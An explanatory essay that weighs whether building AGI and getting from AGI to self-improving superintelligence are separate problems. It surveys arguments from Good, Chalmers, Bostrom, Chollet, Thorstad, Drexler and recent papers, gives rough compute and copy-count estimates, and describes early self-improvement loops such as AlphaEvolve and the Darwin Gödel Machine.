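# From AGI to self-improving superintelligence: are they one problem or two?

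## What are the two steps, and what would make them separate?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans, including large groups of experts, in virtually every domain. Many researchers expect AGI to lead to superintelligence. They reason that a system with human abilities can do AI research and help build a better system, which can then do that research better still. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. The term covers both a program that rewrites its own code and a system that designs an entirely new successor. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) also applies it to cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out.

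The path from today's AI to superintelligence can be divided into two steps. The first is building AGI, and the second is getting from AGI to superintelligence by using AI to improve AI. Writers disagree about how large each step is. Some doubt that there are two, because they expect superintelligence to follow AGI with so little extra effort that only one real problem remains.

### Where AGI ends and superintelligence begins

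Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit recent definitions. It uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Today's models already outperform people at many tasks, so the first system to meet this definition will be far above the median on some of them. It might write software better than nearly anyone but plan a long project only about as well as the median person.

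They set a much higher bar for superintelligence. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and it must finish in about a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem. Even ten thousand experts would put in 100,000 person-years of work, and the system would have to do at least as well in about one year.

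A system that matches human experts in every field but doesn't exceed them falls between the two definitions. Other writers reserve "AGI" for that system. Their definition makes the first step longer and the second shorter, so two people can disagree about how far superintelligence lies beyond "AGI" while expecting the same course of events.

### Good's argument and its starting point

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI ability rises much faster than human researchers could have raised it, comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and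 human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

This argument depends mostly on how Good defines the machine. He begins with one that already far surpasses every human designer, so it follows almost trivially that it can out-design them. The argument does not address whether a machine at the level of an ordinary person could start the process. The median person cannot design a better AI system, so a machine that merely matched the median person would have to make up the difference by being faster, more numerous or much better at some skills than others. The philosopher David Chalmers later built a version of the argument that starts at human level.

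Good also left the size of the later gains open. Ord observes that Good's text only implies the repetition, in which one system creates the next, which creates a third, and so on. Suppose the first machine has ability 1 on some scale, the second has 1.5, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 2.

Elsewhere Good did estimate how much more it would cost to go beyond human-level intelligence. B. V. Bowden had said on television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. In the 1965 paper, Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. He offered no argument for the figure. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had gone into more detail. The main problem,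 he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but a "further small percentage increase in cost" would be enough to match the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

These prices rest on the assumption that intelligence depends largely on how many artificial neurons the builder can afford. Good acknowledged that this could be wrong, because a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries do. But he thought other factors, such as the limits on the size of a human head, better explained why people are not cleverer. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the level of gifted humans, though he thought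 this unlikely.

Good's earliest version of the idea, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), includes a threshold. He expected no mechanical brain to be really useful until it came near a "critical size", after which the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones. Turing had said something similar in 1951, when he predicted that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

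Good's dates for the first step were wrong. In 1959 he guessed it would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, and in 1962 he guessed 1978. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* repeats another of Good's forecasts, that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century. These misses count against his judgement of the first step, but his estimate of what the second step would take remains untested, since nobody could try it before completing the first.

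### Seed AI: self-improvement from the bottom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, put self-improvement at the start of an AI's development. His term "seed AI" appears in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). The entry *Seed AI* in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong describes a program that rewrites its own source code without human help. The program starts with minimal intelligence and improves over many rounds until it reasons as well as a human, and perhaps better. The entry calls the program an AGI from the outset, but the word can only refer to its general design at that stage, because its ability starts far below a person's.

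If a seed AI worked, the same process would take it through both steps. Reaching human level would have no special importance, and nearly all the difficulty for its makers would be in building the seed. The AI companies of the 2020s instead trained large models on human-generated data and then began using those models in AI research. As a result, human-level ability and self-improvement are now developing together, and both are only partly achieved.

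*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) separates three levels of self-modification, summarised in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). At the lowest level, a program changes its own code without necessarily getting better at anything, as some computer viruses do. At the middle level, it improves its performance within a fixed method and meets diminishing returns. At the highest level, it improves its own ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues find no deployed system that has convincingly reached the highest level.

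### Four milestones

Discussions of what happens "after AGI" often run four events together:

- AGI itself.
- Full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do all the research work of an AI laboratory without human researchers.
- Self-sustaining improvement, when progress keeps up or accelerates without growing human effort.
- Superintelligence.

None of these milestones guarantees the next. A system that only just matches the median human on every task could not staff a research laboratory, while a system that is superb at programming and experiments but has poor social judgement perhaps could, so whether AGI or automated research comes first depends partly on the definition of AGI. A fully automated laboratory might still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than its machines' ability to find them. Improvement that sustains itself for a while can also stop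 early. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth in finite systems typically follows an S-curve, and they treat the point where it begins to level off as unknown.

Superintelligence might arrive without recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues list four routes to it from AGI, which can run in parallel: larger scale, a new paradigm in algorithms, collectives of many AI agents, and recursive improvement. For the first route, they imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's hardware allows, and find it hard to deny that such a population would amount to superintelligence. That is plausible for work that divides into many small pieces, but less obvious for work that depends on rare ability, because a million people of median talent could not replace a department of first-rate physicists.

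### Three ways to measure a step

Calendar time is the measure that matters most to anyone who has to prepare for the result. Researcher-years measure the labour in a step, whether people or machines supply it. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a system needs less computation to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method halves the computation needed for a given result, effective compute doubles on the same hardware.

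Genewein and colleagues estimate the recent growth of effective compute from three factors. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the researchers round down to tenfold growth a year. They stress that every factor is uncertain and that other published estimates are higher.

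A made-up example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose 2,000 researchers take five years to reach AGI while effective compute grows tenfold a year. The first step then takes 10,000 researcher-years and a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute. Suppose the second step needs another 10,000 researcher-years and a further hundredfold rise in effective compute, and that 100,000 copies of the new AGI take over, each doing the work of one researcher. They supply the labour in a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. The second step therefore takes a fiftieth of the calendar time, the same number of researcher-years, and two tenfold increases in effective compute instead of five.

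The five-week estimate assumes that labour is the only constraint. Nobody builds data centres that fast, so nearly all of the hundredfold rise in effective compute would have to come from better algorithms, which researchers find partly through experiments that take time to run. If effective compute kept growing only tenfold a year, the same step would take two years, however many AI copies were available to do the research. So people may agree about how much research superintelligence requires but disagree about whether it would arrive weeks or years after AGI.

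Researcher-years also become harder to count once machines do the research. Ord explains that recent economic models calculate the quantity of AI labour by multiplying the computing power devoted to research by the efficiency of the AI, so doubling the efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. He warns that these models describe an explosion of labour but leave out growth in intelligence, since an AI could also use its research time to make its successors cleverer. He therefore regards them as something of a lower bound on what might happen. This warning matters a good deal for the size of the second step, because the DeepMind definition of superintelligence is based on what a system can achieve, which neither effective compute nor the number of copies measures directly.

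### Three senses of "separable"

Asking whether the two steps are separable could mean any of three things. The simplest is whether one step could happen without the other. The computer scientist J. S. Hall grants, for the sake of argument, that humans can eventually create an artificial mind as intelligent as they are. That mind could then create another at the same level. It does not follow that either could improve itself without limit, so AGI might exist without superintelligence ever following.

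Hall's point sharpens an older idea of the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Zhang and colleagues quote at length. In the late 1940s von Neumann began to study machines that build other machines. He thought that below a critical size each machine can produce only something simpler than itself, and that above it a machine can produce others of equal or higher complexity, in a process that may become explosive. Hall in effect separates "equal" from "higher". Much then depends on whether human-level ability is above the threshold for producing machines of higher complexity. If it is, AGI already has the means to take the second step; otherwise, the machines need something else to reach that threshold. Von Neumann never defined complexity precisely, so his theory can't be used to settle the question.

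Zhang and colleagues think the two steps may call for different insights or resources. They propose that sustained autonomous self-improvement requires introspection, meaning a system's capacity to simulate its own operations and aim changes at them. They find only partial forms of it in current language models. One of their examples is Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, but whose gains level off after a few rounds. Another is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies its own code but still relies on external benchmarks to tell good changes from bad.

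This evidence is weaker for the second step as a whole than for self-modification. Human researchers have improved AI for decades without being able to simulate or rewrite their own brains, and they rely on external benchmarks too. An AI could work the same way, building its successor from training code and experimental results. Zhang and colleagues call introspection a candidate requirement for complete self-modification within a formal setting, and they say their verdict on current models is an architectural assessment that the mathematics alone does not prove.

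A need for new insights would not make the second step hard for people either. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to require a better understanding of the brain or of human thought. He declined to guess what principles its successors would use, because machines would design those successors. The later machines could have little in common with the first, yet they might still require almost no effort from human researchers.

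The difficulty of one step may or may not be good evidence of the difficulty of the other. If AGI took another forty years because good ideas in AI are generally scarce, that would be a reason to expect slow progress afterwards too. But if everyone had simply missed one crucial idea, we could infer little from the delay about what came next. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks today's language models will not reach AGI, but he guesses that getting from the first impressive system of the right kind to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. So the steps can be inseparable in practice, with the second following the first almost at once, even if the difficulty of the first is almost no guide to that of the second.

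The table sorts four positions by the human research effort and new computing resources that each step requires. Sorting by calendar time would make the differences less clear, for the reason the five-week example gives. Genewein and colleagues appear twice because they describe a range of possible futures without choosing among them.

| | Second step easy | Second step hard |
|---|---|---|
| First step easy | A scenario from Genewein and colleagues: current trends carry AI to human level within years, and automated research then speeds up progress with every round. | A scenario built on Zhang and colleagues: language models reach AGI, but their self-improvement stalls for lack of introspection. |
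| First step hard | Good in 1962: the lizard is the main problem, and after the baby, Newton costs a small percentage more. | Another scenario from Genewein and colleagues: the current paradigm reaches its limits before AGI, and beyond AGI each equal gain takes exponentially more effective compute. |

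## Is human-level intelligence enough to start self-improvement?

Good started with a machine that already surpassed every human designer. Most later argument concerns a machine that can do about what a person can. People who think such a machine is enough to start self-improvement expect that its makers can push the same method further, and that as a program it can do things a person can't, such as copy itself. Sceptics answer that billions of human-level minds have already lived and none has rebuilt itself.

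### Chalmers's three premises

The most careful version of the case for yes comes from the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

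1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops a system from using an ability it has, such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. A lack of ability is not a defeater, so the argument would fail if human-level machines were unable to go further.

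Chalmers supports Premise 1 by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster.

Premise 2 depends on how the first AI is created. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but parents can't improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain emulation, which reproduces a brain's internal processes in software, isn't clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising. For example, someone who has trained a human-level system can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. If the first AI is an emulation, Chalmers expects it to help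 researchers find an extendible method.

On this argument, AGI could lead to superintelligence even if AGI itself were no use at AI research. Its builders could extend the method themselves, and machines would only have to take over the design work once they were better at it than the builders.

Machine learning has extended well so far, but today's systems learn mainly from human writing and human concepts. Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that such systems cannot form new concepts from raw data, so individual systems level off near human level. More training of the same kind might then produce something like an extremely well-read person. They suggest that getting past this limit may require learning through interaction. If so, machine learning would be less easily extendible than Chalmers supposed.

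### Does a better mind design a better mind?

Chalmers supports premise 3 by turning Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. Call the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, a person or a machine, AI₀. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by a margin δ. Suppose that any system that exceeds its creator by δ can also design a system that exceeds, by δ, the best its creator could design. AI₁ can then build an AI₂ that exceeds it by δ, AI₂ can build AI₃, and so on. If δ is a ratio, the gains compound. At 10% per generation, AI₄₉ is more than 100 times as intelligent as AI₀.

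The argument depends on that supposition, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis would fail if, for example, each gain were half the one before. A first gain of 10% would then lead to a total gain of only about 21%, however many generations followed.

In the 10% example, the thesis only has to hold for 49 generations, and only for one type of system. Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence and can use a specific ability, such as programming, instead. Let G(x) be system x's programming ability, and let G′(x) be the greatest programming ability that any system built by x could have. Programming ability amplifies itself if we can build a system that programs better than we do, and if any percentage increase in G brings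 at least as large a percentage increase in G′.

Whether growth in G matters beyond programming depends on which other abilities rise with it. Suppose scientific ability becomes 100 times greater only when programming ability becomes 1,000 times greater. If programming ability grew 10% per generation, this would take 73 generations instead of 49. If scientific ability hardly depended on programming, the process would produce a very capable programmer that made no scientific discoveries.

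In this version, overall human-level intelligence matters less than the ability that feeds back into further improvement. Chalmers accepts that the process could in principle begin well below human level, but he thinks humans, through creating AI+, are the clearest case of a system with the required ability.

His evidence for proportionality is weak. He suggests that Alan Turing differed only a little from an average person in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad finds two faults with this example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). First, it comes from a single moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionality would hold over many generations of machines. Second, it confuses intelligence with design ability. Many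 of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" doesn't help, because it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

I find no answer to either point in Chalmers's paper. He claims only a prima facie case and calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle.

 

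### When the system does most of the work

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, another philosopher, describes the start of an explosion in terms of a crossover, the point after which a system contributes more to its own improvement than people do. He distinguishes this from the human baseline, which is what a typical adult can do with today's information and tools, and from the civilisation baseline, which means matching humanity's combined intellectual ability.

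A system can reach the human baseline long before the crossover. Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 researchers and builds a system that does exactly one researcher's work. One copy supplies 1/2,001 of the laboratory's effort. With 2,001 copies, the system would supply just over half, so it could reach the crossover without any copy becoming more capable. But the laboratory also depends on chips, software and published research from elsewhere. If the work behind these counts as work on the system, the crossover requires many more copies.

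Bostrom's argument for a short gap relies on a relationship that Thorstad writes as a formula. The rate of improvement equals optimisation power (design effort weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort each unit of improvement takes). *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reconstructs the steps. Interest in a promising project brings in enough effort to carry it to the crossover. After that, the system's growing ability adds to the optimisation power, and if recalcitrance doesn't rise much, superintelligence follows within minutes to years.

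*Superintelligence 6* also points out that the argument still needs an estimate of how much the effort will grow and how far away the crossover is. Projects often attract more effort without growing large enough to rival the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs. The number of copies that a laboratory could run provides part of that estimate.

### What a program can do that a person cannot

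Each human researcher takes decades to train, but a program needs training only once. Genewein and colleagues point out that its operators can then copy it, along with everything it has learned since, and can pause, restore or start copies as needed.

Programs can also pool what they learn. If one copy spends a week on an experiment that fails, the others can study the full record. Copies with the same design can even combine the internal adjustments each one makes as it learns. Studying a record of someone else's decisions doesn't always teach what making them would, but human researchers have to condense their experience into papers and conversations, which others then have to interpret.

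More computing power can make a program think faster or consider more possibilities at once. Chalmers treats speed as separate from intelligence, but he considers what could happen if both improved together. Suppose a system takes two years to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and each successor does the same at its own faster speed. The generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits rule out infinitely many generations, but he doubts that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

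Finally, a program's design is written in code, which engineers or the program itself can edit and test. Genewein and colleagues compare this with the slow pace of genetic change in humans, and suggest that changes to the basic design could matter far more for AI than they have for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

### Ten million copies

A rough calculation shows how much copying could add. Take a computing cluster that performs 10²¹ operations a second, about as many as a million chips of the class of Nvidia's H100. At 20% utilisation it delivers 2 × 10²⁰ useful operations a second. If each copy of a human-level system needs 2 × 10¹³, the cluster can run:

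(10²¹ × 0.2) ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 10⁷, or ten million copies.

The computation per copy is the least certain input because nobody knows how much an AGI would need. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two operations per active parameter for each token (word fragment) it produces. The assumed figure would therefore be enough for a model with a trillion active parameters to produce ten tokens a second, which is faster than people speak. A system that had to reason at length to match a person would need more.

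The calculation also leaves out memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a million of them provide only 8 gigabytes per copy, including each copy's share of the model. The calculation doesn't reserve any chips for training new systems or running experiments, either. The table shows how the result changes under less favourable assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000,000 |
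| Half the chips go to experiments | 5,000,000 |
| Utilisation is 5% | 2,500,000 |
| Each copy needs 100 times as much computation | 100,000 |
| All three changes together | 12,500 |

Even 12,500 copies would be a large research staff. They could work 168 hours a week instead of 40, matching the working hours of about 52,500 people. An operator could also run fewer copies at higher speed, as far as the hardware allows.

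The calculation measures working hours rather than research, so it matters for the second step only if the first AGI is good at AI research.

If Genewein and colleagues are right that a large enough population of such systems would amount to superintelligence, the systems would not need to be redesigned to reach it. But they acknowledge that extra copies don't make any single copy more intelligent. The superintelligence would belong to the organisation and would depend on how well the copies worked together.

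A chess game described in Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) gives some reason for doubt. Playing alone, Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky blames the crowd's defeat on the inefficiency of human speech. AI copies could exchange information much faster, but they would tend to share the same blind spots and duplicate each other's work. Human groups benefit from having different specialists, and Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far near-identical models can benefit in the same way.

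They also claim, more modestly, that even if AGI is no better than people at AI research, it could plausibly speed up the research by working faster and in greater numbers. This would continue until something else, such as the wait for experiments, limited progress. This is the best-supported part of the case that human-level intelligence is enough, because it doesn't depend on the proportionality thesis or superhuman insight.

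### Billions of minds and no redesign

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, rejected the idea of runaway self-improvement in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he argues that if a single human brain could design an intelligence in one lifetime, then "over billions of trials, it would have already occurred". Mind Matters also asks why, if we can't design an intelligence, we should think we can design a machine that can. That question is about whether people can build human-level AI, but this section is about what would happen after they did.

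Chollet's count of billions of trials is misleading because almost none of the people he counts had a computer or tried to build an intelligent machine. An AGI's operators could also copy it, change the copy, test it for a day and keep whichever version did better, which people who wanted a better brain couldn't do with their own.

Humans have general intelligence but have not redesigned their brains, which shows that general intelligence is not enough by itself to start self-improvement. The argument that human-level AI could start it therefore has to rest on combining that intelligence with copying, speed and a design that someone can edit.

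### Networks that cannot read themselves

Access to its own code may help an AGI less than it seems. If the AGI is a language model, its training code is readable, but its abilities lie in its parameters, a vast set of numbers that no programmer wrote. Human researchers can't simply read from these numbers how the model solves a problem, and the model would have the same difficulty.

Zhang and colleagues give this worry a formal basis. They propose that sustained autonomous self-improvement requires introspection, and they begin with von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, which consists of the machine and a tape that describes it. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that a program can obtain its own complete description and compute with it. The simplest example is a quine, a program that prints its own source code.

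They use the same technique to construct a program that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine. They prove that such programs allow complete self-modification and that this two-part architecture is necessary for it. They also prove that improvement is undecidable in general: no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that a threshold separates systems with an adequate description of themselves from systems without one. Below this threshold, self-improvement may stay partial, rely on outside support or degrade. For a bare language model, the description would have to cover the parameters, though not necessarily by listing every number. Current models don't have such a description, although some systems can change their prompts, their stored skills, their parameters or the code around the model. Zhang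 and colleagues also cite experiments in which models without outside feedback failed to correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it.

An AGI could still build a successor the way human researchers do, because a new training run replaces the old parameters. Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes, and human researchers found those changes without being able to read the networks they were improving. The undecidability result also applies to human researchers, who still make progress by testing.

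So opacity mainly hinders a mind that edits itself directly. Either way, a system needs outside feedback to find out whether its successor is better.

### Does it take a civilisation?

Chollet argues more generally that most human intelligence resides not in individual brains but in civilisation, in its books, computers, mathematics and accumulated knowledge. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He thinks civilisation as a whole may eventually create a superhuman AI, but that this AI could not create a greater one by itself, any more than one person could.

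He adds that people with exceptional IQs don't gain exceptional control over the world, and that science already builds on its own results without speeding up. In his view, physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky argues that differences between people are weak evidence of what other minds could do. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. Likewise, the smartest chimpanzee's inability to build a rocket doesn't show that humans could never reach the Moon. He also disputes Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. He guesses that if researchers thought 1,000 times faster, AI progress might speed up 50-fold, even with the same computers. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames human bureaucracies.

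These replies work better for a superhuman system than for a human-level one. A brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's might well do what no person can, but somebody has to build it first, and a human-level AGI falls within the range Chollet describes. The 50-fold figure is a guess about faster researchers and isn't based on any measurement.

A better answer to Chollet's objection is that an AGI could be copied. Millions of AGIs with access to most of what people have written would resemble a civilisation more than a person. The objection therefore holds against one isolated AGI but is much weaker against a data centre full of them. It still has some force there, because copying a program doesn't supply the factories, laboratories and great variety of people that a civilisation also includes.

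The economist Robin Hanson holds that progress comes mostly from many small innovations spread across an economy, so one project is unlikely to outpace everyone else for long. He notes that Bostrom's diagram of a takeoff shows the human and civilisation baselines as flat while the project's capability rises past them. That would make sense only if the project kept its innovations to itself and the tools available to everyone else hardly improved.

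Algorithmic efficiency has improved through many small gains, which fits Hanson's picture. But his objection is mainly about whether one project could pull far ahead of everyone else. If thousands of firms ran AGIs and sold each other the resulting improvements, AI would still be improving AI. The second step could still happen, though across many firms and perhaps more slowly. Hanson gives a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover by one laboratory, but much less reason to doubt that human-level systems could start self-improvement.

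### Starting is easier than continuing

Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but his main objection is to the growth that is supposed to follow. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Thorstad argues that claims like this need strong evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not evidence that the growth will last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from that period projected an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect world population to level off at around 11 billion.

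He also gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow. Physical limits and bottlenecks can hold back the whole process, and good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. A better angler may catch the remaining fish faster, but they will still be harder to catch than the first ones. Artificial researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who looked for them.

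Thorstad also argues that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to computing power. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

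This part of his case depends heavily on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, and a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither the rating nor the odds measure how much better a system has become at designing its successor. Chalmers, arguing the other side, faces the same difficulty. He admits that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure on which it fails.

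Thorstad's central objection still stands, because Chalmers and Bostrom give reasons to think that self-improvement could begin but don't show that it would continue through many generations. But Thorstad allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Human-level AI could therefore improve itself for a while, and perhaps reach a modest form of superintelligence before progress slows.

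Yudkowsky expects far more from self-improvement than Thorstad does, but he also thinks the outcome depends on how much improvement each round of work produces. He calls this the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning the extra ability a mind gains by working on larger brains, faster brains or better designs for itself.

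## Could AI research be automated before AGI exists?

Most of the arguments so far begin with a machine with general human-level ability, though Chalmers allowed that a specific ability, such as programming, might be enough. A system that was excellent at designing and training AI models could improve its successors even if it could not run a shop or argue a case in court. If such a system is easier to build than AGI, self-improvement could start before anyone has built AGI, and the automated researchers could do much of the remaining work. People would then have one hard problem to solve, building the automated researcher.

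### What an automated laboratory would have to do

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses the term ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", for AI that can fully automate AI research. Davidson and Houlden admit that this is vague, because a company could replace each researcher with one slightly better system or with a million far better ones. They therefore specify that ASARA can replace every human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That multiplies the company's research labour by 900. A company with 2,000 researchers would have 60,000 artificial ones, doing as much thinking as 1.8 million people.

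This definition requires no ability outside AI research, but how much it requires within AI research is less clear. In one passage, Davidson and Houlden describe systems that match top human experts in every part of the work. In another, they say ASARA is probably closer to a system that matches the best programmers but lags behind on research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. A laboratory using the second kind of system might still need people to choose its direction, in which case its research would not be fully automated.

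### Drexler's research services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could come to improve itself without any single general-purpose system. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services. One might translate languages, another design chips, and a third search for better training methods. Some services develop others. A better training method produces a better chip designer, and better chips speed up the next search for training methods. The whole collection improves, although no program rewrites itself and none can do everything.

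AI research could be automated before AGI exists because it already consists of separate tasks. Drexler lists developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. These tasks are loosely coupled, and none requires a system that is competent at everything. He argues that combining them in one self-transforming agent would make the engineering harder without improving performance. He therefore expects advanced AI services to come before any AGI agent.

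He also argues briefly that automation will eventually reach every part of AI research. His premises are that advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, piece by piece, and that the parts of AI research people still do are human tasks. The conclusion follows, but the first premise covers every human task, so the argument gives no reason to think that AI research will be automated before law or medicine. That order has to depend on the claim about loose coupling.

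In Drexler's modest examples from 2017, programs tuned the settings used to train neural networks, discovered better rules for adjusting a network's parameters, and found better architectures. People had defined the range of possibilities that each program searched. Drexler expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight "for some time to come", while automation sped up the testing of those insights.

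Drexler's route to automated AI research ends with something close to AGI. He equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and his finished collection of services has that ability, although no single agent has all of it. If AGI is defined by what a system can do, regardless of how it is organised, then Drexler describes a way to build AGI by automating research first.

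AI companies have since taken a less modular path than he imagined. One language model can write code, read papers and plan experiments, and it learned these skills through the same broad training that covered history and cooking. This weakens the case that skill at AI research will arrive well before other abilities, because so far they have improved together. But they have improved unevenly, and the self-improvement loop needs only the research skills.

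### How definitions change the order

A system that only just matched the median person could not do the work of an AI laboratory's researchers, so AGI by Genewein and colleagues' standard could exist for some time before AI research was fully automated. AI research could also be automated first, if a system matched the best AI researchers at their work but fell below the median person at many other tasks, such as learning an unfamiliar job over a few weeks.

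Under the stricter definition, an AGI matches experts in every field. AI research is one of those fields, so a system can't be an AGI until it can do AI research. Full automation of AI research therefore becomes possible no later than AGI, and earlier if any other field proves harder to automate.

Definitions of automated research differ just as much. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) defines ASARA as any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. The definition is broad so as not to lead the researchers interviewed, and the coding assistants of 2025 arguably met it. The table shows how the order of the two milestones depends on both definitions.

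| | Automated research means a meaningful contribution | Automated research means doing all the work |
|---|---|---|
| AGI means the median person | Automated research is probably first | Either could be first |
| AGI means an expert in every field | Automated research is first | Automated research is first, or the two arrive together |

Whether AI research counts as automatable can also depend on cost. A team led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, counts it as automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). By this standard, the research would not count as automatable if AI could do the same work only at ten times the price. The paper also points out that a company might keep employing people after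 AI meets the standard, because of regulation or slow adoption.

### Three small loops that work

AI systems have already improved parts of AI development in small, closed loops. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program. An automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve helped train the successors of the Gemini models it runs on by finding a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in their training. The operation became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%.

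People still chose the problems and wrote the evaluators, and the Gemini models that proposed the changes stayed fixed during the search. The two percentages imply that the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so speeding it up could have saved at most about 5%. A full cycle, including training a new Gemini model, took months.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in the same year, worked on itself more directly. It is a coding agent, a language model with tools and instructions that let it edit software. The agent modified its own tools and instructions, and each new version took a programming test and joined an archive from which later versions could branch. In 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. On a second test,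 Polyglot, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes it made included adding finer editing tools and generating several solutions to choose from.

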